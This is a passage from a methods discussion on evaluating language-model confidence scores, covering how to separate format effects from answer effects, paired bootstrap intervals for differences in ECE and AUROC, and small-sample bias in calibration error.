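One can object that nobody uses a confidence score this way. Users get an answer and a confidence from one system with one prompt, and if asking for confidence in words makes the answers worse, that is a drawback of asking for it that way. Kim and Kang accept that their design doesn't compare complete systems. In two of their three contexts, the token score is for an answer the model didn't produce in that context.

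The objection holds when the goal is to choose a system. Each prompt should then keep its own answers and labels, and the comparison should include accuracy and the share of questions with a usable reply. But that comparison can't establish whether a model's confidence is consistent across formats, because a difference may come from the answers. Cacioli's verbal prompt was clearly a bad system, but its failure is almost no evidence of how well those models can express confidence in words.

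A study can answer both questions by adding one more run. Let *M*(*a*, *f*) be any measure, such as AUROC, computed for the answers from prompt *a* with confidence read in format *f*. The difference between two complete systems then splits into two parts:

$$M(2,2)-M(1,1)=\underbrace{M(1,2)-M(1,1)}_{\text{format, same answers}}+\underbrace{M(2,2)-M(1,2)}_{\text{answers, same format}}$$

The extra run collects confidence readings in the second format for the answers given under the first prompt. Starting from the second prompt's answers can give a different split, so both splits are worth reporting.

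### Paired intervals for differences

When two formats are applied to the same answers, the paired bootstrap also gives an interval for the difference between their ECEs. If two ECEs each have a standard error of 0.02 and their errors correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.013. Treating the formats as independent would give 0.028.

Any claimed change in the gap should have its own interval, computed by the same resampling. If the gap's interval excludes zero in one context and includes it in another, the two gaps may still be almost equal, so this isn't evidence that the context matters. Kim and Kang computed an interval for the change itself, which excluded zero in 19 settings for ECE and 17 for AUROC. Had they used only point estimates, they would have counted 13 settings where the better score under AUROC flipped, instead of 8.

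A study that samples several replies to each question should resample whole questions when computing confidence intervals, as Xi and colleagues do with ten replies per question. If the errors of replies to the same question correlate at 0.5, treating the ten replies as independent would make the confidence interval for an average less than half as wide as it should be.

Resampling doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE in small samples. Xi and colleagues' best-calibrated score, from a classifier on the model's internal activations, had an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 replies. In ten random subsets of 500, its ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) reports that for models with small calibration errors, ordinary bootstrap intervals contain the true value much less often than they should. The bias is largest for well-calibrated formats,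 so it tends to shrink their measured advantage over badly calibrated ones. A paired interval for the difference in Brier scores avoids this problem.
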